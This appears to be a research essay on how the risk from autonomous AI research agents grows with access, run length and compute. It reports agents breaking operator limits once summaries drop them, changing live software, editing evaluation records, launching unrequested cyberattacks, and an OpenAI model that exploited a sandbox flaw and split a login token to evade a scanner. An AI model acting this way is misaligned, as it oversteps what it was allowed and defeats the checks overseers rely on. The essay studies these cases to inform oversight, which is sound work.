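Each row combines 300 runs. Making the unsafe action available raised violations by 9.33 percentage points when the limits were visible and by 55 points when they were not. Ying and colleagues give the difference between those effects, called the interaction, as 45.7 points. It would be zero if the effects of the two factors simply added together. Goal pressure had a much smaller effect. In the runs with dropped limits and an unsafe action available, it raised violations from 49.3% to 60.7%, and one of the five models committed slightly fewer violations under pressure.

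Ying and colleagues then tested ten new kinds of task, each of which put agents under pressure, dropped the limits and made an unsafe action available. Agents broke the rules in 62% of 250 runs. When the researchers restored the limits and repeated the tasks, agents committed no violations in another 250 runs, although the unsafe tool was still available.

The researchers also checked whether summarising itself caused the violations. In the four tasks with the highest violation rates, agents never broke the rules when they had the full conversation or a summary that kept the prohibitions. When the summary left the prohibitions out, agents broke the rules in 87% of runs. That rate is probably higher than it would be for typical tasks, because these four were chosen for their high violation rates, but it is still far above 0%.

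In one of these tasks, the operator told an agent to plan how to return a company's live software to an earlier version, but not to carry out the plan. A preliminary check failed. When the agent's summary included the prohibition, it reported the problem and asked the person in charge for a decision, but the same model changed the live software when the summary omitted the prohibition. This failure is serious for the operator but easy to fix, since the scaffold could copy the limits into every summary.

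### What the Tencent results say about research agents

The two zeros in the table are less informative than they look, because the experiment counts a violation only if an agent takes an unauthorised action with an outside effect, and agents without such an action available could not commit one. Half of the interaction pattern therefore follows from the definition. Since both of those values are zero, the 45.7 points are the gap between 55% and 9.33%, which is the effect of dropping the limits when an unsafe action is available.

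That effect is real and large, but it isn't an effect of capability. The five models differed in ability, and their violation rates in the ten new tasks ranged from 30% to 92%. But Ying and colleagues didn't set or separately measure capability, and the models also differed in training and usual behaviour. Dropping the limits changes how likely a model is to attempt an unauthorised act, so the experiment is closest to a test of propensity and access. It supports the idea that access is necessary for harm by action, but it can't show whether wider access is worse with a stronger model.

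Two of the six original tasks resemble AI research. In artifact recovery, an agent had to find a missing file using only its own project's resources. It could break the rules by fetching the file from elsewhere, and did so in 39% of runs. In evaluation optimization, an agent working on a model's performance could break the rules by editing the evaluation record, and did so in only 2% of runs. Both figures are averages over all eight combinations, including the four where no violation was possible.

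In the published totals, artifact recovery had 78 violations, but only 50 of its runs combined dropped limits with an unsafe action. At least 28 violations must therefore have happened while the limits were visible. The whole experiment had exactly 28 such violations, so all of them came from this task.

Agents that could see their limits broke them in 28 of 50 runs of artifact recovery and in none of the 250 comparable runs of the other five tasks. When the limits were dropped, agents broke the rules in all 50 runs of artifact recovery, but in only 4 of 50 runs of evaluation optimization. The headline finding that visible limits nearly eliminate violations depends heavily on the task. The later tests, where restoring the limits brought violations to zero, did not include artifact recovery.

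A likely reason is that the permitted outcome in artifact recovery was to report failure. The agents had run out of approved places to look, and they could get the missing file by taking one forbidden step. Similar situations are common in AI research, because experiments fail, files go missing and a blocked agent can usually think of another route. In the training week, an agent that can't load a data set from the approved store might fetch a copy from somewhere else even though its instructions still forbid it, whereas an enforced limit would stop it.

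The low rate in evaluation optimization is more reassuring, because tampering with scores is one of the main worries about research agents. But the rate comes from a single simulated task, so it is weak evidence of how agents would behave during a week of work on a real cluster.

The researchers also dropped the limits on purpose. They did not measure how often an ordinary summary loses a prohibition by accident, and a company would need that rate to turn 55% into a forecast. "Loss of control" also covers much smaller events here than it usually does, such as deleting three emails. Stix and colleagues rank such events by severity and by how hard they are to stop, and most of these would count only as a "deviation" in their taxonomy. The experiment measures how often agents violate a limit, but it does not estimate the L in the formula.

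### Two models with the same access

The British AI Security Institute came closer to testing capability in September 2026, when it gave two OpenAI models the same access in a simulation. An early version of Astra, running without OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse, completed an unrequested harmful attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

The newer model, Astra, was about 4.6 times as likely as Sol to do harm with identical access. A score based only on tools and supervision would rate the two setups as equally risky, so this result is a strong reason to include a measure of the model itself. It is less clear whether that should be capability or propensity, because a count of completed attacks reflects both. Astra may have attempted the attack more often, or both models may have attempted it equally often and Sol may have failed more.

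The comparison also can't show whether capability and access add or multiply, because it covers only one level of access. It corresponds to a single column of the table of invented numbers, and the strong model can be worse within a column under either formula. The formulas differ in how the gap between the models changes with access.

### An experiment that would separate the formulas

To tell the formulas apart, researchers would have to test at least two models in the same simulation, each at the same two or more levels of access. Every level should allow some access, because with none the definition would decide part of the result, as it did in Tencent's experiment. Software should also enforce the limits, so that a model can't exceed them just by ignoring an instruction.

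Researchers could account for propensity by running each experiment under two sets of instructions. In one set of runs, they would order the models to attempt the forbidden act, which would bring propensity close to 1, so only capability and access would explain the success rate. In the other, they would give the models an ordinary research task and count both attempts and successes. Comparing the two would show how much of any gap between models comes from some models trying more often.

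Suppose the weak model succeeds in 0.5% of runs with narrow access and 5% with wide access, and the strong model succeeds in 2% with narrow access. If the effects of capability and access add, the strong model should succeed in 6.5% of runs with wide access. If they multiply, it should succeed in 20%. With 1,000 runs for each combination of model and access, that is 65 successes against 200, a gap that chance would hardly ever produce.

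The cells with narrow access would be harder to measure. A rate of 0.5% means about five successes in 1,000 runs, so chance alone could halve or double the estimate. Researchers could raise the rates by choosing an easier task, but if the weak model already succeeded nearly every time, the strong one would have no room to do better and they could not detect any multiplication. Artifact recovery, where every agent broke the rules once the limits were gone, would be a poor choice for that reason.

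Adding a third level of access would be a stricter test of whether capability and access multiply, since doubling access should double the success rate if nothing else changes. The researchers should also record whether the agent used access it was given or access it obtained for itself. If the strong model's success rate barely falls when its access is narrowed, and the logs show it getting around the restriction, then g is high and the capability-first view gains support.

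Repeating the experiment with an easy harm, such as deleting a shared data set, and a difficult one, such as poisoning it without leaving a trace, would help test whether access can replace capability. If it can, the gap between the models should shrink on the easy harm and stay wide on the difficult one. A company would then need tight access controls on every model to prevent easy harms, and tighter ones on its best models to prevent difficult harms.

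None of this would measure the harm from wrong results that people trust. To measure that, the researchers would have to plant errors in some of the agents' write-ups, give the write-ups to real reviewers, and see which errors the reviewers acted on.

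## How risk grows with run length

The formulas for capability and access treat a job as a single attempt. An agent that works for a week takes thousands of steps, and any of them could go wrong. Risk should therefore grow with run length, but how fast depends on why agents go wrong. "Length" also has several meanings, which people often confuse.

### Three kinds of length

Running time is how long the agent works, measured in hours or steps. Task length is how long the same work would take a person. The check interval is how long the agent works before a person looks at what it has done.

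An agent's running time, the time a person would need for the same work, and the time between human checks can differ widely. Suppose the kernel task takes the agent an afternoon and would take an engineer two days, and the engineer checks on the agent every few minutes. The training week takes seven days, might take a person two months, and has no check until the end. Running time measured in hours can also mislead, because an agent that spends six days waiting for models to train takes few steps.

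METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI agents, is based on how long tasks take people. METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve to an agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this isn't how long an agent can act alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could share them out. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

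OpenAI measures its agents' running time in "agent workdays" of eight hours of continuous work, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. By October 2026, OpenAI's researchers were using 5.7 agent workdays per person per day, eleven times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). That is more than 45 hours of work in a day, which is possible only because researchers run several agents at once. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how long any one agent runs.

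An agent that runs for longer has more chances to do harm, and a longer interval between checks gives a mistake more time to spread. Task length mostly measures capability, but it matters for risk because a company whose agents can finish longer tasks has a reason to let them run for longer.

### Repeated exposure

The simplest model gives every step the same small chance p of being harmful, whatever happened before. A single step is then harmless with chance 1 − p, and n steps in a row are all harmless with chance (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one harmful step is

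1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the risk per step, p, is 0.001, the risk over a whole run is about 9.5% for 100 steps and 63% for 1,000. To keep the risk of a 1,000-step run at 1%, a company would need to reduce p to about one in 100,000.

When the chance of at least one harmful step is small, it is close to n × p, the number of steps times the risk per step. Extending a run from 100 steps to 1,000 adds about 54 percentage points if p is 0.001, but fewer than 9 if p is 0.0001. Anything that raises p, such as wider access or a stronger tendency to break rules, makes a long run riskier. The chance of at least one harmful step levels off as it approaches 100%, but the expected number of harmful steps keeps rising in proportion to n.

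More frequent checks don't necessarily change these figures. If a person reads the log every 100 steps and lets the agent continue, the agent still takes 1,000 steps, with a 63% chance that at least one is harmful. But a harmful step now goes unnoticed for about 50 steps on average, instead of about 500. Catching it earlier helps a great deal if the mistake can be corrected, as with badly filtered data, but much less if the agent deleted the only copy of a data set.

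### When the simple formula fails

An agent's steps are not independent of each other. It may have a fixed disposition to break rules or to follow them, so that it either misbehaves early or never does. It may notice and fix its own mistakes. It may also drift as it builds on earlier errors or loses track of its instructions, for example when context summaries drop the operator's limits, as in Tencent's experiment.

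The table compares four invented agents that all have a 9.5% risk of going wrong within 100 steps. For the last two, the risk within n steps is 1 − exp(−(n/s)ᵏ), where s sets the scale and k sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is the chance of going wrong at the next step if nothing has gone wrong yet. It falls as the run continues if k is below 1, rises if k is above 1, and stays constant if k equals 1.

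| How the agent goes wrong | Risk at 10 steps | At 100 steps | At 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Fixed disposition | 3.8% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| Falling hazard (k = 0.6) | 2.5% | 9.5% | 33% |
| Rising hazard (k = 1.5) | 0.3% | 9.5% | 96% |

In the fixed-disposition case, there is a 9.6% chance that the model breaks a rule on one step in twenty, and otherwise it never breaks one. After 100 steps without breaking a rule, it is almost certainly the second kind, so a longer run adds almost no risk. This reasoning holds only if those steps gave the model an opportunity to act on its disposition. A model inclined to tamper with its successor's training data will look harmless until somebody gives it such data, which might happen on the sixth day.

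A company that tests its agent only in 100-step runs can't tell from the overall failure rate which row applies. If it then deploys the agent for 1,000 steps, the risk could be anywhere from 10% to 96%.

### The half-life of an agent

The best evidence about the shape of the curve comes from METR's data on whether agents finish their tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant hazard, meaning the same risk of failure in each minute of a task, fits those data about as well as METR's own curve. Task length is measured by how long a person would need. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task.

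Under this model, an agent succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks up to about a seventieth of its half-life. Ord took the good fit as a hint that long tasks are chains of smaller ones, and that agents recover badly when one of these fails. People seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate of about 0.4% at twelve hours (Ord's figure of about 6% is for six hours), but their actual rate was above 20%.

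Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with the formula used for the last two rows of the table. He found that k was below 1 for every model (between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones) and about 0.37 for people. On this reading, an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Ord gave up the constant hazard in February 2026 because of this result, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He added that Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but their estimates of the 99% horizon, the figure a cautious company would want, differ by a factor of 20.

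Mixing easy and hard tasks could also make the hazard appear to fall, even if the agent never becomes more reliable during any task. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of a hard task and 10% in each hour of an easy one, and that half the tasks are hard. It succeeds on 70% of one-hour tasks. If the hazard were constant across all tasks, it would succeed on 6% of eight-hour tasks. It instead succeeds on 22%, because nearly all the successes are on easy tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

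In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that METR's curve alone can't distinguish the two explanations and proposed using repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard within each task is constant, an agent should succeed at a two-hour task as often as it succeeds twice in a row at a one-hour task, and if the hazard rises, it should succeed at the two-hour task less often than that. In METR's data, Zhao found no clear case of a falling hazard. The comparison pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the best models in the older release and for nine of ten leading models in the newer one, but for none of those ten when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people.

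Zhao's test also depends on a one-hour task resembling the first hour of a longer one. If long tasks are harder for agents in ways that human time doesn't capture, the hazard would appear to rise even if agents never deteriorated. Someone would have to run the same task at several lengths to find out. Until then, a company shouldn't assume that an agent will become more reliable after a good first day.

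All of this concerns failure to finish, not harm. An agent that gives up on a bug fails without doing harm, and a run may count as a success even if the agent tampered with the scoring script. The hazard of harm could change over a run in a different way from the hazard of failure.

### Whether longer runs fail less coherently

Run length may also change the kind of mistake an agent makes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and divided their error into two parts:

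error = bias² + variance

An agent's error can be divided into bias, which repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes between attempts. If thirty copies of an agent all recommend the same bad data mixture, the error is mostly bias, but if they recommend many different bad mixtures, it is mostly variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

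Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. To check whether this was only because harder tasks take longer, the researchers also split attempts at the same question into a longer and a shorter half. Variance still made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer attempts, although both halves were about equally accurate.

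Hägele and colleagues conclude that very capable AI is more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, longer runs would make agents less predictable without making them more like schemers. In their tests, averaging many answers reduced the variance, and a company could repeat a training week and compare the recommendations. It often can't do this with an action such as deleting a file, because it can't restore the earlier state and try again.

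The result is less reassuring than it sounds. Incoherence is the share of error that is random, so it can rise while the amount of bias stays the same. Random errors can also be very harmful, and a rare deliberate act of sabotage might barely affect the average. The models tested were from 2025, and the tasks were far shorter than a week.

The tasks also had clear right answers, so the researchers thought models were unlikely to have learned to pursue the wrong measure of success. They warn that bias could dominate as models improve if the objective is badly specified. An agent told to spend a week raising a benchmark score has such an objective.

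### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that a model built for very long runs disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI then gave some staff access to the model under monitoring and saw failures that its tests before deployment had missed.

In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system. The contest rules required submissions on the public site GitHub, so the model tried to post there instead. When the sandbox blocked it, it searched for about an hour until it found a flaw in the sandbox, then posted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked.

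A longer run gives an agent more attempts at the same barrier. If each attempt has a 2% chance of working, an agent that tries 50 times has a 64% chance of getting through. In the formula for a model that widens its own access, more attempts raise g, the chance that the model obtains access the company withheld. The agent needs both the time and the disposition to keep trying.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that scored them. A scanner blocked it after detecting a login token in its code. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces, reassembled them when the program ran, and openly described this as a way around the scanner. OpenAI concluded that judging actions one at a time isn't enough, because each can look acceptable while the whole sequence has a result nobody would approve.

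OpenAI paused internal use and made four changes before access returned:

- It turned the incidents into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, after finding that its models got worse at this as runs went on.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole course of a session and can pause it, leaving the user to decide whether to continue.
- It gave users better means to inspect what the model had done.

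OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged every miss to be of low severity. One miss was a command that timed out but would otherwise have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine. OpenAI restored limited access under continued monitoring and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

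The memory problem is direct evidence of drift, and OpenAI says that training against it kept the model aligned for longer. The evidence on the monitor is weaker, because the replay was small and the company graded its own misses. OpenAI also ran no monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, so monitoring could not have helped there.

### What the current figures show

METR's time horizons became harder to interpret in 2026 because, as METR (2026) acknowledged in January, even its enlarged task set had relatively few tasks that the newest models failed. When an agent succeeds at nearly everything, the task length at which its estimated success rate falls to 50% depends on a handful of long tasks and on the choice of curve. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the newsletter Understanding AI points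 out. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May, it added a notice that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's new set of tasks includes much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

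A company can't necessarily rely on an agent with a 40-hour horizon at 50% success to do a week's work. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. If that ratio still holds, the agent's horizon at 80% success is about 7 to 10 hours.

OpenAI's figures for its own research are much lower. The September post in its series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), claimed a "research intern" that could carry out some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The follow-up of 18 November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), gives success rates for agents working on their own:

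| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, with launching training runs at 35%. OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may come from a change in which tasks researchers hand over.

These rates fall more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. If we take the middle of each range, 46% at three hours would imply about 21% at six, well below the 35% that OpenAI reports. But researchers choose what to delegate and may give agents only the long tasks that look manageable, so the slower fall could be another case of mixing easy and hard work.

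Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's benchmark greatly overstates what agents can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. He is probably right that a one-week horizon on METR's tasks doesn't carry over to work at OpenAI. That doesn't make long runs there safer, because a company can let an agent run for a week whether or not it is likely to succeed, and a failing agent has more reason to look for a forbidden shortcut.

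Few studies have measured misbehaviour, as opposed to failure, in very long runs. Bhati cites SWE-Marathon, a test in which coding agents processed an average of 27.2 million tokens (short pieces of text) per run. No agent setup succeeded in more than 30% of its runs, and the researchers saw reward hacking in 13.8% of all runs. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 2.4% of their agents' attempts at alignment research. The tasks differ too much to tell how much of the gap is due to length.

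### Capping a run when the agent leaves notes

A company worried about long runs might stop every agent after 100 steps and start a fresh one. Whether this lowers the risk depends on how the hazard changes during a run. Ten fresh runs with a 9.5% risk each have a combined risk of 63%. One 1,000-step run with a constant hazard has the same risk, so the cap doesn't help unless the company also does less work. If the hazard rises during a run, the cap lowers the risk, because one long run would have had a risk of 96%. If the hazard falls, the cap raises the risk, because one long run would have had a risk of only 33% and every restart brings back the dangerous early steps. Restarting the same model also doesn't remove a fixed disposition, because the disposition belongs to the model.

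This calculation assumes that each new run starts from nothing. In practice, agents leave notes, code and trained models for the next run, because they could hardly finish a long project otherwise. The notes make ten short runs behave more like one long one. They preserve lessons from the agent's mistakes, but they can also preserve a false assumption or a list of the ways it has already tried to get out of the sandbox. A background script can also keep running after the agent that wrote it has stopped.

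Work can also pass between agents that nobody meant to connect. OpenAI quickly withdrew the speedrun result that its model had posted to GitHub, but other contestants had already seen it. One was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. Claude built the method into its own entry and credited the source. The content was harmless, but a corrupted data set or a working exploit could spread the same way. Limiting the length of either agent's run would not have prevented the transfer.

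Capping run length therefore helps more by creating a time to check the agent than by limiting exposure. When a run ends, the company can stop leftover processes, cancel the agent's logins, and have someone read the notes before the next run receives them. If it does none of this, each run is shorter but checks are still a full week apart.

The case for and against capping run length rests on argument so far. A direct test would give the same job to one long run, to ten short runs with shared notes, and to ten short runs without them. If the runs with notes broke rules about as often as the long run, and the runs without notes broke them less often, drift would be passing from one run to the next through the notes.

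## How compute and the number of agents change the risk

Even if a company stops every run after an hour, its agents can do an enormous amount of work if it runs thousands of them at once or gives each one a large share of the cluster. How much an agent gets done in an hour depends partly on its compute.

### What compute buys

An agent can use compute to think longer, run more copies of itself or do larger experiments, and each makes different harms easier.

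A language model writes text in tokens, and each token takes some computation. With a larger token budget, an agent can try more ideas on one problem and recover from more dead ends. In the training week, it might use the extra tokens to find a mistake in its filtering code or a flaw in the software that enforces its limits. Longer thinking therefore matters most for harms that take skill, such as getting past a barrier or poisoning a data set so subtly that reviewers miss the change.

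Ten copies of an agent working in parallel can test ten data mixtures in the time one copy needs to test one. They can also try ten ways around a barrier at once, and they produce ten times as much work for people to check.

With enough compute, an agent can train a new model. It might train a helper with a skill the agent lacks, or one without the safety training that the company gives its own models. False results from large experiments are also harder to catch, because a reviewer can easily repeat a run that cost $10 but will hardly ever repeat one that cost $1 million.

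Even an honest agent can mislead people if it runs enough experiments. Suppose a change to training code does nothing, but has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement because timings vary. An agent that tries 20 such changes has a 64% chance of finding at least one that seems to work. METR (2026) saw this kind of error when it gave several models the NanoGPT speedrun and continuous access to four nodes, or groups of AI chips. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their final code was no faster than their starting code. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though smaller than those recorded in their logs.

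### How results change with the token budget

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models different token budgets on a set of narrow cybersecurity tasks. Success rose steadily with the budget. About 8% of the tasks took at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. On a software engineering benchmark, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results by about 25%.

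Longer attacks show the same trend. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, another AISI study, used a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the token budget improved the result by roughly the same amount, a pattern called log-linear scaling. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and this required no technical skill from the operator. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more.

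Log-linear scaling can make a test with a small token budget very misleading. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of attempts with 1 million tokens, and each tenfold increase in tokens adds 15 percentage points. With 100 million tokens, it would succeed in 40%. A company that tested the agent with the smaller budget and deployed it with the larger one would underestimate its success rate by a factor of four.

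AISI found that extra compute helps most when agents can check their own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the standard budget.

For a research agent, this probably means compute helps more with breaking through barriers than with deceiving people. An agent that attacks a sandbox learns at once whether the attack worked. An agent that wants a reviewer to accept a false conclusion gets no feedback until the reviewer has read its work, and it may not get a second chance. It could use compute to have copies of itself review its drafts, but it wouldn't know how closely they resembled the real reviewer. AISI's tests didn't cover this kind of sabotage, so the difference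 is a guess.

Increasing the token budget is also an inefficient substitute for using a better model. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* concludes that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens, and that models trained with more compute score higher at any token budget. To make up for a tenfold cut in training compute, a developer would need about 25 times as much compute when running the model. This gives some support to laws that use training compute to decide which models they cover. The plateau seems to conflict with AISI's finding that performance did not level off, but the two studies cover different tasks, and AISI's agents might have levelled off somewhere beyond 100 million tokens.

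### The Erdős problems

A test on unsolved mathematics shows in more detail what extra money buys. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a benchmark of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. To solve one, an AI has to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each of five models got one attempt per problem and had to stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none.

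Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. These totals don't isolate the effect of a larger budget, because the setup and the number of attempts also changed.

A pricing mistake makes the comparison more informative. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the software charged Astra's tokens at the prices of a cheaper model, so the failed attempts in the benchmark run actually cost $545 to $572. The researchers later corrected the scores and did not count any solution that had actually cost more than $300.

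| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution | Result in the benchmark run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | Solved, but over the $300 limit |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | Solved |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | Solved |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | Failed after at least $545 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | Failed after at least $545 |

Astra needed a larger budget for problem 1, which it disproved during the benchmark run for $405. It needed another attempt for problem 548. It failed after spending at least $545 and proved the problem in a separate attempt for $363, perhaps by luck or because the setup had changed. Either explanation could fit problem 571. Longer thinking and repeated attempts both seem to have helped, and a test that allows only one cheap attempt can miss both effects.

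Most of the extra spending produced no solutions. Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems without solving any. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that "spending more finds more", which is fair for the three additional problems, but they also call for a systematic study of how the number of solutions grows with the budget.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. The count includes solutions by any method and any model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of compute. Still, it showed within weeks that Astra's 3% score was not the limit of what AI could do.

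### Why compute and capability are hard to separate

A test with a $300 budget measures what a model does with $300. The model may be capable of much more with sufficient resources, so a low score is reassuring only for agents that will work with a similar budget.

More compute can raise two factors in the product formula for risk. Suppose more compute raises the chance that an agent can reach what it needs from 0.05 to 0.25, and the chance that it then succeeds from 0.1 to 0.2. The change in access alone would multiply the risk by five, but the two changes together multiply it by ten. A company that considers only how compute affects access would therefore underestimate the new risk by half.

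The obvious remedy is to test a model with at least as much compute as its agents will have. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular also recommend large token budgets for testing recent models. Evaluators can estimate how large a budget they need from how long a task takes a human expert. The Decoder reports that this time predicted how many tokens an agent would use across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks.

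But ordinary tests are much smaller than the largest projects inside AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents generated 130 billion tokens, 1,300 times AISI's limit of 100 million. Evaluators can hardly use that many tokens on every dangerous task, and a trend that holds up to 100 million tokens may not continue to 130 billion.

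Spending more on an agent doesn't always produce much more progress. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person achieve equal improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. For the speedrun, METR estimated that each 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in human labour, and that the agents had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,000. One explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so doubling the budget doesn't double the gain once they have used those up.

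The same could be true of harm. If an agent knows five ways to attack a sandbox and none of them works, more compute won't help unless it lets the agent invent a sixth. However, METR tested models older than Astra on a single problem, and its estimate of the cost of human labour was very rough.

### How much companies use now

Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. OpenAI instead reports agent workdays, with 5.7 per researcher per day in October, so the two companies' figures aren't comparable. By mid-October, over two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than 10% at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

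Spending has grown quickly too. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of agents rose from a little over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 a day in October. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day in October, more than Epoch AI spent on the whole benchmark run of 68 problems.

These amounts are what an outside customer would pay at OpenAI's list prices, not the company's own computing costs. In September, OpenAI counted anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. If it used the same definition in October, the median researcher may do little research of their own.

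None of these figures measures discretionary compute. A researcher might have approved all of the experiments behind a $23,000 bill, or none of them. The bill also covers only running the agents, not the chips they use for experiments. In METR's speedrun test, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thought its agents ran experiments inefficiently, so the share elsewhere may be lower, but experiments could still cost more than the amount OpenAI reports for running the agents. Neither company has published what its agents' experiments cost.

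### The case for measuring discretionary compute

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to measure discretionary compute because it determines how much agents can do before they need a person's approval, and because compute limits AI research. They quote an interview in which Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that a leading AI company with a hundredth of the compute would probably make slower progress than we see now, even if it employed all the world's most brilliant people.

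Brown's estimate illustrates the general point well, but it is an informal guess about an extreme case and doesn't show what would happen with half the compute. OpenAI has survey evidence about smaller changes. It asked research staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. They evidently thought a moderate loss of compute would hurt less than losing the agents, although people's answers about such trades may be unreliable.

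A more serious problem is that progress and harm need different amounts of compute. An agent can delete a shared data set, edit a scoring script or write a false summary with almost no compute. In the training week, it could recommend a bad data mixture after using its whole compute budget or after running no experiments. A smaller budget would prevent none of this, but it would do more to stop an agent from training a capable helper, running thousands of copies of itself or searching for weeks for a flaw in the company's software.

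A limit on each agent may also fail to limit the group. Suppose each of ten agents may use 1,000 chip-hours. The first could train a model for 1,000 chip-hours, save it to a shared folder and leave it for the next agent to continue. If each agent did the same, the ten would spend 10,000 chip-hours on one model without any agent exceeding its limit. To prevent this, the company would have to count all the compute that went into the model, no matter which agents started the training runs. Pistillo and colleagues anticipate this problem and propose measuring what a group of agents can use if they can coordinate.

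Limiting one use of compute can also shift it to another. In August, OpenAI required Astra to run in more secure research environments. During the following week, the computing hardware assigned to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but about 85% of the freed hardware went to other models. People made this shift, and OpenAI regarded it as legitimate. An agent with a flexible budget could make the same kind of shift, so a company that restricts one type of experiment also needs to watch the others.

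A budget also doesn't control what an experiment is for. With 1,000 chip-hours, the agent in the training week could compare data mixtures, or it could train a model to write code that the company's monitors won't flag. Both would appear as 1,000 hours in a report on discretionary compute. The company would need a record of what each run was meant to test and a way to verify it.

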